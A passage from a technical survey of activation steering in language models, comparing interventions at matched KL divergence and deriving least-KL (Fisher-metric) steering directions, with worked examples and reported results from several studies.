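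Matching KL explains some of this flattening. Suppose the steering vector has 3.6 times the quadratic KL of perpendicular directions at the same norm, and that those directions have no effect on the behaviour. A mixture with a cosine of 0.5 to the vector then needs a larger norm than the vector to reach the same KL. The quadratic approximation predicts that it has 74% of the vector's effect, instead of the 50% expected at equal norm. At a cosine of 0.3 the prediction is 51%, still well below the measured 73%.

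The result for perpendicular directions is harder to explain. The isotropic controls raised the score by an average of 1.12, about a quarter of the steering vector's effect. Under the formula, the average should be zero, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely and their effects cancel. The terms that the formula leaves out clearly matter at this budget. The increase may occur because almost any disturbance weakens the model's original preference for agreeing with the user.

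*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found something similar when steering models towards saying they didn't know an answer. On questions where a model gave inconsistent wrong answers, the steering vector raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in three models. Steering in a random direction at the same KL divergence raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Without that control, readers could wrongly credit the whole increase to the vector's meaning.

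### Which claims passed

Luo and colleagues also tested whether steering vectors worked on new questions, and whether the model was correcting errors or just disagreeing more often. Their results distinguish between these different meanings of "the steering worked".

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Reversing the vector reverses the effect | Passed in Qwen, with a change of −3.90 |
| The score improves on new factual claims | Passed in one of three models |
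| The model chooses the right answer more often on those claims | Failed in all three |
| The model corrects mistaken users without doing worse with correct ones | Passed in one of four tests |
| People find more correct facts when the user is wrong, without a loss when the user is right | Passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, failed in Qwen |

In all four tests, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, which would usually count as success. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the model may have become more inclined to contradict people. Comparing interventions at equal KL can't distinguish this tendency from factual correction, because both move probability from agreement to disagreement.

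A strict test is uninformative if no vector can pass it, so Luo and colleagues ran it on four other cases, with 999 controls per family. Vectors for continuing English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen and DeepSeek, including the part about the worst-affected items. Vectors for reducing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three passes depended on the assumption that the signs of the pairs are interchangeable, and even a small violation of that assumption could have overturned them.

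The main experiment covers one behaviour, one layer and one model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The result is still a good reason to use more than one family of controls, because with only the isotropic family, the sycophancy vector would have looked much more distinctive than it was.

### Matching the effect instead

The opposite design adjusts every intervention to produce the same behavioural effect, then compares their KL divergences. Wang and colleagues used this design to test the steering method described in the next section. They set the probability of a target word form, relative to its alternative, to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, then measured KL divergence on all the other tokens. They used bisection to find the intervention strength that gave each probability.

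For weak interventions, both designs rank directions in the same order. Rearranging the formula gives

κ ≈ ½(Δs)² · vᵀGv / (vᵀ∇s)²

If one direction has twice the effect of another at the same KL, it reaches the same effect with a quarter of the KL. A ratio of 4 in a paper that compares KL at equal effect can therefore describe the same advantage as a ratio of 2 in a paper that compares effects at equal KL.

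Matching interventions by their effect makes sense when an application requires a certain amount of change, such as refusing 95% of harmful requests. It is less suitable for random controls, because many of them will never reach the target. Wang and colleagues excluded cases where either method missed a target. For one of the older methods, this left only 198 of the 600 GPT-2 cases, and the methods may differ most in the excluded cases.

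### Measuring the whole curve

Measuring effect and KL at several strengths shows whether the result depends on the KL budget. In the example, the direction (−1, 1, 0) first raises the third token's probability from 0.1 to about 0.118, at a KL of 0.15 nats. At higher strengths, the second token's probability keeps rising and the third token's falls, returning to 0.1 at a KL of 0.63 nats and then dropping below it. A study of the third token could therefore find a positive, zero or negative effect, depending on the budget.

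Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that this rise and fall is typical in a simplified language model. As steering strength increases, most tokens' probabilities peak and then decline. Tokens from the target concept peak at higher strengths than the others, so over some range of strengths their probabilities are still rising while those of unrelated tokens are falling. The strengths at which tokens peak also vary with context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions in eleven language models.

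A practical compromise is to measure the effect at a few strengths and interpolate to estimate it at the budget. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses six strengths and interpolates along the square root of KL, because the effect should be nearly linear in that quantity for weak interventions. It then repeats the comparison at budgets from a quarter of the original to four times as much. The best steering directions stayed closer to the difference in means than the best probes did, so that conclusion doesn't depend on a single choice of κ.

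Extending a result to another KL budget is risky without such measurements. In 12 tests, Luo and colleagues found that KL grew with the square of the intervention strength, as expected, but the effect per square root of KL wasn't constant. KL can still follow the quadratic approximation after the effect on behaviour has begun to level off.

### Choosing a strength from a KL bound

A KL budget can also help choose the strength of a single steering vector. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* does this for models that write out long reasoning before answering. It builds a vector from 50 pairs of wordy and concise solutions, then looks for a strength that keeps the KL divergence of each prediction below 0.001 nats.

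The paper proves that

KL ≤ ¼a²α² + ¼aLα³ + (1/16)L²α⁴

Here a is the length of Jv, the logit change per unit of strength, and L is an upper bound on how quickly the Jacobian changes along v. The method finds the strength at which the first two terms reach the budget, then reduces it slightly to allow for the third.

If L is close to zero, the rule becomes α = 2√κ / a. This equals √(2κ/c) when c = a²/2, the highest value c can have for a given a. The value of c reaches this maximum only if the logit change moves two equally likely tokens in opposite directions and no other token has any probability. In all other cases, the rule gives a lower strength than the budget allows.

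How far the exact KL falls below the budget depends on the direction. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the rule gives (−1, 1, 0) a strength of 0.141, which produces an exact KL of 0.0068 nats, and (0, 0, 1) a strength of 0.2, which produces only 0.0019 nats. The rule is therefore useful as an upper limit but not for comparing directions, since the two have very different KL values.

The difference can be very large with a real vocabulary. In the earlier case where each of 100,000 logits moves up or down by the same amount, the rule would allow a KL divergence of at most about 0.00000002 nats when the limit is 0.001 nats. The quadratic approximation avoids this problem because it weights each logit change by the token's probability.

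The guarantee also depends on a and L being upper limits at every position. The paper estimates a as the median over 50 activations, so about half of them exceed it, and estimates L from the 95th percentile of local measurements. The looseness of the bound may make up for this, but the paper doesn't report the KL divergence that its chosen strengths produced. In addition, the derivation covers a change to only one activation, while the method steers every generated token and earlier steered activations affect later predictions.

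The strengths worked well in practice. On a set of 500 maths problems, steering a 7-billion-parameter model cut the average response from 3,984 to 1,543 tokens, while accuracy barely changed (88.8% to 89.0%). When the researchers varied the strength, accuracy began to fall near the value the rule gave. However, the rule is so conservative for some directions that it could easily give a strength far below the best one for another vector.

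A limit of 0.001 nats per token allows a total of about 4 nats over 3,984 tokens, which is enough for the intended large change.

### What equal KL leaves unequal

Two interventions with the same average KL divergence can distribute it differently across prompts. If the effect on each prompt is proportional to the square root of its KL, then 0.01 nats on every prompt has ten times the average effect of 1 nat on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. Setting the strength separately for each prompt would remove this difference, but the comparison would then no longer describe a steering vector with one fixed strength.

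Two interventions with the same KL divergence can also affect different tokens. At 0.01 nats, the direction (0, 0, 1) raises the third token's probability to 0.148, compared with 0.108 for (−1, 1, 0). If that token begins a dangerous answer, the two interventions aren't equally safe.

Equal KL doesn't guarantee equal fluency or accuracy. In the earlier example, two compression methods at 0.10 nats moved Gemma-3-4B's maths score in opposite directions, and the same can happen with steering. Researchers therefore have to measure fluency and accuracy separately at the matched strength.

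A match at one KL budget does not carry over to another, so we have to search for matching strengths again at each new budget. If we multiply both matched strengths in the worked example by ten, the KL divergences are 1.14 and 1.80 nats.

### What to report

A paper should say whether its KL budget is a sum or a mean over tokens. SteerCheck uses a budget of 0.1 nats over 16 tokens. Its formula suggests a mean per token, which would make the total about 1.6 nats. If 0.1 were the total, the mean would be about 0.006 nats per token. A paper should also state the order of the distributions in the KL divergence, the reference prompts and the source of the scored text.

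The paper should also report each intervention's final strength and measured KL, how KL varied between prompts, and how many controls couldn't reach the budget. It should explain how the researchers sampled the controls and give their cosine similarities with the steering vector. The behaviour results should include at least one lower and one higher budget.

The matching tolerance matters when results are close. By the square-root formula, varying the KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 nats could change an effect by about 5% in either direction. In SteerCheck, the steering vector's effect was only 3% above the 95th percentile of the sign-randomized controls. The tolerance probably changed the effect by less than 5%, because the effect was already levelling off, but a tighter match would have made the comparison more convincing.

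## Using the quadratic cost to design an intervention

Researchers usually choose a steering vector first and then measure the KL divergence it causes. With the quadratic cost, they can instead specify the change in behaviour they want and calculate the direction that achieves it with the least KL divergence. In experiments, directions calculated this way usually disturb the rest of the output less than ordinary steering does. However, most of those experiments calculate a new direction for every prompt, which people rarely do in practice.

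### The least-KL direction

Let u = αv be the complete change to the activation, and let ∇s be the gradient of the behaviour score s. The problem is to minimize ½uᵀGu subject to uᵀ∇s = Δs, where Δs is the required change in the score.

At the best u, no small adjustment that leaves the score unchanged can lower the cost. The gradient of the cost, Gu, must therefore be parallel to ∇s. If G has an inverse, this gives

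u = Δs · G⁻¹∇s / (∇sᵀG⁻¹∇s)

KL ≈ (Δs)² / (2∇sᵀG⁻¹∇s)

The direction G⁻¹∇s is Amari's natural gradient, applied to activations instead of weights.

Suppose an activation has two entries, G = diag(4, 0.25), the behaviour gradient is (1, 1) and the required change is 1.

| Direction | Change u | Length of u | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | 0.531 |
| Least KL | (0.059, 0.941) | 0.943 | 0.118 |

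Equal changes to the two entries raise the score equally, but a change to the first has 16 times the quadratic cost. The least-KL solution therefore gets 94% of the score increase from the second entry. Its vector is a third longer than the vector along the gradient that gives the same increase, but it causes less than a quarter of the KL divergence.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on this reduction. If the most sensitive direction has k times the quadratic cost of the least sensitive, the quadratic cost of steering along the gradient is at most (1 + k)²/4k times the minimum. In the example, k = 16 and the ratio equals this limit, about 4.5. If the gradient were (1, 0) instead, the two methods would give the same direction and therefore the same quadratic cost.

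The formula simplifies when an intervention can shift the logits freely and the score is an average of token scores. The gradient is then F times the token scores, and multiplying by the inverse of F gives back the token scores. In the three-token example, where the politeness scores are 0, 1 and 2, the least-KL way to increase politeness is therefore to shift the logits along (0, 1, 2). At a KL of 0.01 nats, this raises average politeness by 0.100, compared with 0.085 and 0.072 for the two directions tested earlier.

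### Why G needs regularization

Multiplying by G⁻¹ divides each component of the gradient by the output's sensitivity in that direction. In GPT-2 Small these sensitivities differ by a factor of tens of millions, so a tiny gradient component, or a rounding error, in a direction of low sensitivity can dominate the result.

Suppose the activation in the example has a third entry with a quadratic cost of 0.000001 and a gradient of 0.01. The formula now changes the third entry by 96 and barely changes the other two, with a predicted KL of only 0.005 nats. But this prediction is unreliable because the quadratic approximation may no longer hold for such a large step.

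The usual remedy is to replace G with G + μI, which penalizes length. With μ = 0.01, the solution has length 0.97 and a predicted KL of 0.117 nats. As μ becomes very large, the solution's direction approaches that of the plain gradient. Wang and colleagues set μ to the median positive eigenvalue of G so that the result doesn't depend on the units of the activations.

If some eigenvalues are exactly zero, one can use the pseudoinverse, which inverts G only along the directions with nonzero eigenvalues. This loses nothing when the score depends only on the next-token probabilities that G describes, because a direction that changes none of them can't change the score either.

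Other scores can have a gradient along a direction where the quadratic cost is zero. For example, a probe applied directly to the activation may be sensitive to a direction that has no effect on later layers. Moving the activation along that direction doesn't change the model's output, but it looks like effective steering because the probe's score rises while the KL stays at zero. The score should therefore be computed from the output, or from an activation close to it.

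### A test on verb forms

Wang and colleagues tested their method, FishBack, on three changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B at several layers, using 50 or 100 web texts per verb form. They compared off-target KL at equal effect, as described earlier.

They modified the least-KL direction before applying it, because the regularized solution could point almost at right angles to the gradient, and reaching the target would then have taken impractically long steps. They fixed the applied direction's cosine with the gradient at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models, and used the solution only for the rest of the step.

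This change can greatly increase the KL. In the two-entry example, the least-KL direction has a cosine of 0.75 with the gradient. Lowering the cosine to 0.5 raises the KL from 0.118 to 0.501 nats, and lowering it to 0.3 raises the KL to 2.92, compared with 0.531 for the gradient itself. In the larger models, the solution's median cosine was between 0.68 and 0.87, so the fixed value of 0.5 usually turned the step further from the gradient than the formula does. The proof that G⁻¹∇s is optimal doesn't cover the modified direction.

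The table gives the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL to FishBack's, then the share of cases in which FishBack's was lower. The results for the larger models cover only early and middle layers.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (CAA) | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| Difference between two prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
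| Probe directions (ITI) | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| Trained edit (ReFT) | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Fitted affine map (Representation Surgery) | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Best of these five in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |
| Gradient only | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |

The last row is the most informative because it isolates the benefit of G, replacing it with a uniform metric and keeping the rest of the procedure. By the square-root rule, ratios of 1.30, 1.79 and 2.45 correspond to roughly 14%, 34% and 57% more effect at equal KL.

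The first five rows combine this benefit with another, because FishBack calculates a direction for each text and updates it over up to 30 steps, whereas CAA, for example, adds the same vector to every text. The results also varied a lot between cases. Against CAA in GPT-2 Small, the middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.81 to 3.03.

The comparison left out cases where either method missed the target. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, ActAdd reached only 13% of its targets, presumably the easier ones, so its ratio probably understates how much worse ActAdd was.

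In Qwen3-8B, the gradient-only version reached 36% of targets at the early layer and 23% at the middle one, compared with 75% and 68% for FishBack. Wang and colleagues conclude that G also helps steering move towards the target. This is surprising because the gradient is by definition the direction in which the score initially rises fastest per unit of length. Their limit of 30 steps or their choice of step sizes may partly explain the gap.

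The benefit of G nearly disappeared about three-quarters of the way through the larger models. At that depth, only 1 of 18 comparisons was statistically significant in Llama and 2 of 18 in Qwen, compared with 15 of 17 in Llama and 15 of 18 in Qwen at the earliest layers tested. In GPT-2 Small, all 18 were significant even at the deepest layer.

Wang and colleagues attribute the late-layer result partly to more equal sensitivities, which lower the limit on how much an intervention can reduce the quadratic cost. But in Llama's late layer, the quadratic cost of the most sensitive direction was still 3,900 times that of the least sensitive one they kept, so the limit was a factor of about 975. The limit was similar at the middle layer, about 1,000, where 10 of 18 comparisons were significant.

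Their other explanation is that the saving depends on how the gradient is spread over sensitive and insensitive directions. A rough measure of this spread predicted which late-layer cases benefited, with rank correlations of 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen. But in the deepest layer of GPT-2 Small the correlation was −0.41, which they don't explain.

### Dual steering at the output layer

Park and colleagues solve the same problem for the final vector before the softmax, and their solution holds for interventions of any strength. They assume a linear probe β that predicts the concept from this vector.

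Let φ be the probability-weighted average of the tokens' output vectors (the rows of the unembedding matrix). The gradient of forward KL with respect to the changed final vector is φ after the intervention minus φ before it. At the lowest KL for a given probe score, this difference must be parallel to β. Dual steering therefore adds a multiple of β to φ, whereas ordinary steering adds it to the final vector. For a very short step, φ changes by G times the change in the final vector, so dual steering again moves the final vector in the direction G⁻¹β.

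In the three-token example, if the final vector is the logits, φ is the list of probabilities. With β = (−1, 1, 0), dual steering moves probability from the first token to the second and leaves the third at 0.1. Adding β to the logits instead raises the third token's probability to 0.111 at α = 1. For the same odds between the first two tokens, dual steering's KL is only 0.0006 nats lower, because adding β to the logits moves little probability to the third token.

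In a real model, some values of φ are impossible, just as a probability can't fall below zero. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps, recalculating and regularizing G at each one. They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, changing verb forms and switching from English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text, changing objects and colours.

Both methods reached the target concepts, but dual steering generally kept the off-target probabilities closer to the original. In one Gemma example, the goal was to shift probability from verbs such as "maintain" to forms such as "maintains". Ordinary steering temporarily moved a lot of probability to the unrelated token "to", while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. The main results are curves, so there is no average ratio to compare with FishBack's.

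Ordinary steering kept the off-target KL low for several concepts when β was the difference between average activations. In those cases the total probability of the word pairs hardly changed, so little probability could move to other tokens. Even then, steering sometimes changed the ranking of off-target tokens considerably.

The guarantee for off-target tokens assumes that the probe determines the concept's probability exactly and that the odds between the two forms are the same for every word pair. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real probes may not satisfy the first assumption, but found that dual steering still did better when that assumption failed.

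The method applies only to the final vector. Wang and colleagues used the output-layer matrix at inner layers without the Jacobian. In GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, this produced 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target KL as using G, depending on the layer. The results for Llama were inconclusive. In the larger models, the directions were almost parallel to the gradient, so the matrix corrected very little.

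### Natural-gradient steering

Picozzi uses the regularized direction (G + μI)⁻¹∇s at inner layers and predicts, before intervening, how much it will reduce KL relative to the gradient ∇s at equal effect. The earlier formula for KL at equal effect depends on vᵀGv/(vᵀ∇s)². The predicted reduction factor is this quantity for the gradient divided by the same quantity for the regularized direction.

Picozzi checked these predictions in 3,515 comparisons, covering 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median measured saving was 0.967 times the prediction. At the largest of three strengths, the average fell to 0.755, as expected when the quadratic approximation becomes less accurate. These results are stronger evidence for the theory than a high win rate alone, because the calculation also gave the approximate size of the advantage.

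The savings were much larger than FishBack's. In small instruction-tuned models, plain-gradient steering produced 8 to 74 times as much off-target KL when reducing sycophancy, 30 to 190 times as much when making the model prefer true statements about capital cities, and 4 to 550 times as much for writing style. FishBack may have saved less because it fixed part of its step along the gradient, but the models, tasks and measures of off-target change also differed.

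In another test, Picozzi recalculated both directions after each small step and added up the KL between successive outputs. The totals for plain-gradient paths were 11 to 127 times those for paths that followed the other direction. KL doesn't add up along a path, so these totals don't equal the KL between the original and final outputs.

Picozzi's most practical experiment built updates that work on more than one prompt. For each of two behaviours, preferring true statements and avoiding sycophancy, Picozzi took the gradient from four prompts, averaged G over four reference prompts, and applied the resulting update to eight new prompts. The experiment used four base models with 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The average effect on the new prompts was in the intended direction in all 24 settings.

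When the updates had equal effects on the four original prompts, the plain gradient caused about 3 to 6 times as much KL on the reference texts as the update that used G from the reference prompts. Using G from the original prompts caused at least twice as much. However, the reference texts were continuations of the four prompts that Picozzi used to calculate G, so the experiment doesn't show whether the update also limits KL on other text.

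### Penalizing KL while increasing a reward

Another approach is to subtract the quadratic cost from a reward and maximize the result. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* does this for the final vector, with a separate steering vector uₜ at each position of the response:

average reward − w · ½Σₜ uₜᵀḠₜuₜ

The weight w sets how strongly KL is penalized, and Ḡₜ is the averaged Fisher matrix described earlier. If the reward is linear in u, with gradient ∇R, the maximum is at u = Ḡ⁻¹∇R/w. The penalty therefore gives the same least-KL direction, and w controls the strength of the intervention.

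The algorithm, called MISVO, never has to invert Ḡ. It starts with all vectors at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Sample several responses from the steered model and score them.
2. Estimate the reward gradient by favouring the tokens in responses that scored better than the others.
3. Subtract wḠₜuₜ from this gradient.
4. Move each uₜ a short distance in the resulting direction.

Early stopping also acts as regularization. With a steady reward gradient, N steps of size η move the intervention along a zero-cost direction by only ηN times the gradient, however small the eigenvalues of Ḡ are. In the experiments, ηN was 1.6 or 3.2.

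The researchers tested MISVO on 500 open-ended prompts, scored by a reward model, and on 120 programming problems, scored by the share of tests passed. They compared it with taking the best of an equal number of ordinary responses, and with AISP, another method that searches for steering vectors. Each method's score is that of its best response in 256 or 1,024 attempts.

| Task and model | Best ordinary response | AISP | MISVO |
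|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Open-ended, Gemma3-4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3-8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Open-ended, Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Programming, LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Programming, Gemma3-4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Programming, Llama-3-8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

The paper claims the highest average in six of the seven settings, but one of these is a tie with ordinary sampling. For programming, the table shows the better of two AISP settings.

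The same reward model guided the search and scored the open-ended results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the model's flaws. The programming tests are less prone to this problem, but they showed gains of only about 2 to 4 percentage points over ordinary sampling, with standard deviations of up to 2.7 points across three runs.

A smaller experiment with LFM2.5-1.2B compared penalties on 100 prompts. The KL figures, including MISVO's 47.5 nats, are the summed KL discussed earlier.

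| Penalty | Reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic cost (MISVO) | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| None | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| KL itself | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Squared length of the vectors | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| No steering, best of 256 responses | 8.89 | 0 |

The quadratic penalty gave a higher reward than no penalty, with less than a third of the KL. The comparison with the length penalty is much less useful, because at 0.92 nats that penalty had almost stopped the steering, and a weaker one might have done much better. To show that the Fisher matrix improves on plain length, the researchers would have to vary the strength of both penalties and compare rewards at equal KL.

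### Dividing an intervention between denoising steps

Someone steering a diffusion language model must also decide how strongly to intervene at each denoising step. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a budget problem. At step t, a strength of αₜ changes the behaviour by sₜαₜ and costs ½cₜαₜ² in KL. This is the two-entry problem again, with steps in place of activation entries and a diagonal G. The best strengths are therefore proportional to gain divided by cost:

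αₜ ∝ sₜ/cₜ

For the same total KL, the best allocation's effect, divided by that of equal strengths at every step, is

√((Σsₜ²/cₜ)(Σcₜ)) / Σsₜ

With two steps, equal costs and gains of 3 and 1, the ratio is √(10 × 2)/4 = 1.12. If each step has a cost of 1 and the total KL is 1 nat, equal strengths of 1 produce a change of 4, while the best strengths, 1.34 and 0.45, produce 4.47. The advantage grows when the gain is concentrated in fewer steps. If only one step in ten had any effect and all had equal costs, the ratio would be √10, or about 3.2.

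Zhou and colleagues base their schedule on the growth of sparse autoencoder features linked to each attribute, a proxy they use instead of measuring sₜ or cₜ. They steer most strongly when those features grow fastest. In MDLM, for example, topic features complete half their growth in the first 2% of the steps, while sentiment features take 23%.

The proxy matches the best allocation only if feature growth tracks the gain and the cost changes slowly. The second condition is doubtful, because the cost of a given logit shift depends on the model's certainty, which changes during generation.

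They tested the schedule on sentiment, topic and style in four diffusion models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured the attributes with classifiers, and text quality with either perplexity under another model or a language model's fluency ratings. At equal classifier confidence, the adaptive schedule produced better text than uniform steering in 82% of comparisons.

At equal quality, however, it produced higher confidence in only 47% of comparisons. Comparing at equal quality is a closer test of the theorem's prediction of more effect for the same cost, and it shows no sign of an advantage. The result doesn't refute the theorem, because confidence near its maximum leaves little room for improvement and quality isn't the same as KL.

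The theorem also implies that attributes that form over a shorter period should benefit more. In three of the four models, the three attributes ranked as predicted. In any one model, this would happen by chance one time in six, but Zhou and colleagues' pooled test across all four gave a p-value of about 0.007. This supports concentrating the intervention, but without measured costs it doesn't show that the schedule is close to optimal.

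### From verb forms to ordinary steering

Verb forms are an unusually easy target because the researcher knows the wanted and unwanted tokens in advance, can measure the result from a single prediction, and can calculate a gradient for each text. Making a chatbot more cautious, by contrast, usually requires one fixed vector that works on any prompt and throughout a response.

For a fixed vector, the solution has the same form, with G averaged over the reference prompts and the gradient averaged over prompts that test the behaviour. Averaging can remove the whole advantage over using the gradient itself as the direction. Suppose G is diag(4, 0.25) on one prompt and diag(0.25, 4) on another, with a gradient of (1, 1) on both. With a separate direction for each prompt, the approximate KL divergence is 0.118 nats. The averaged G weights every direction equally, so the best shared direction is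 the gradient, which gives 0.531 nats. How much of the reduction in KL divergence remains after averaging depends on whether the same directions are sensitive on different prompts.

Picozzi's results suggest that an update can keep a useful part of the benefit when it is reused, at least in small models and across a few prompts. But that experiment compared the updates with the plain gradient, while people usually steer with a difference in means. Among the single older methods tested in GPT-2 Small, FishBack had the smallest advantage over the difference in means, even though FishBack could adapt to each text.

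Minimizing KL also favours changes that add little to the measured KL, including changes to rare tokens and to behaviour on prompts outside the reference set. A vector chosen without using G might make these changes only by chance, whereas the least-KL solution will make them whenever they help raise the score.

None of these experiments tests a fixed least-KL vector for a broad behaviour in a large chat model, evaluated on whole responses against a difference-in-means baseline. Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to treat G⁻¹∇s as one more candidate direction. A researcher can scale it to produce the same KL as the difference in means, then compare the two vectors' effects and side effects on prompts not used to calculate either one.
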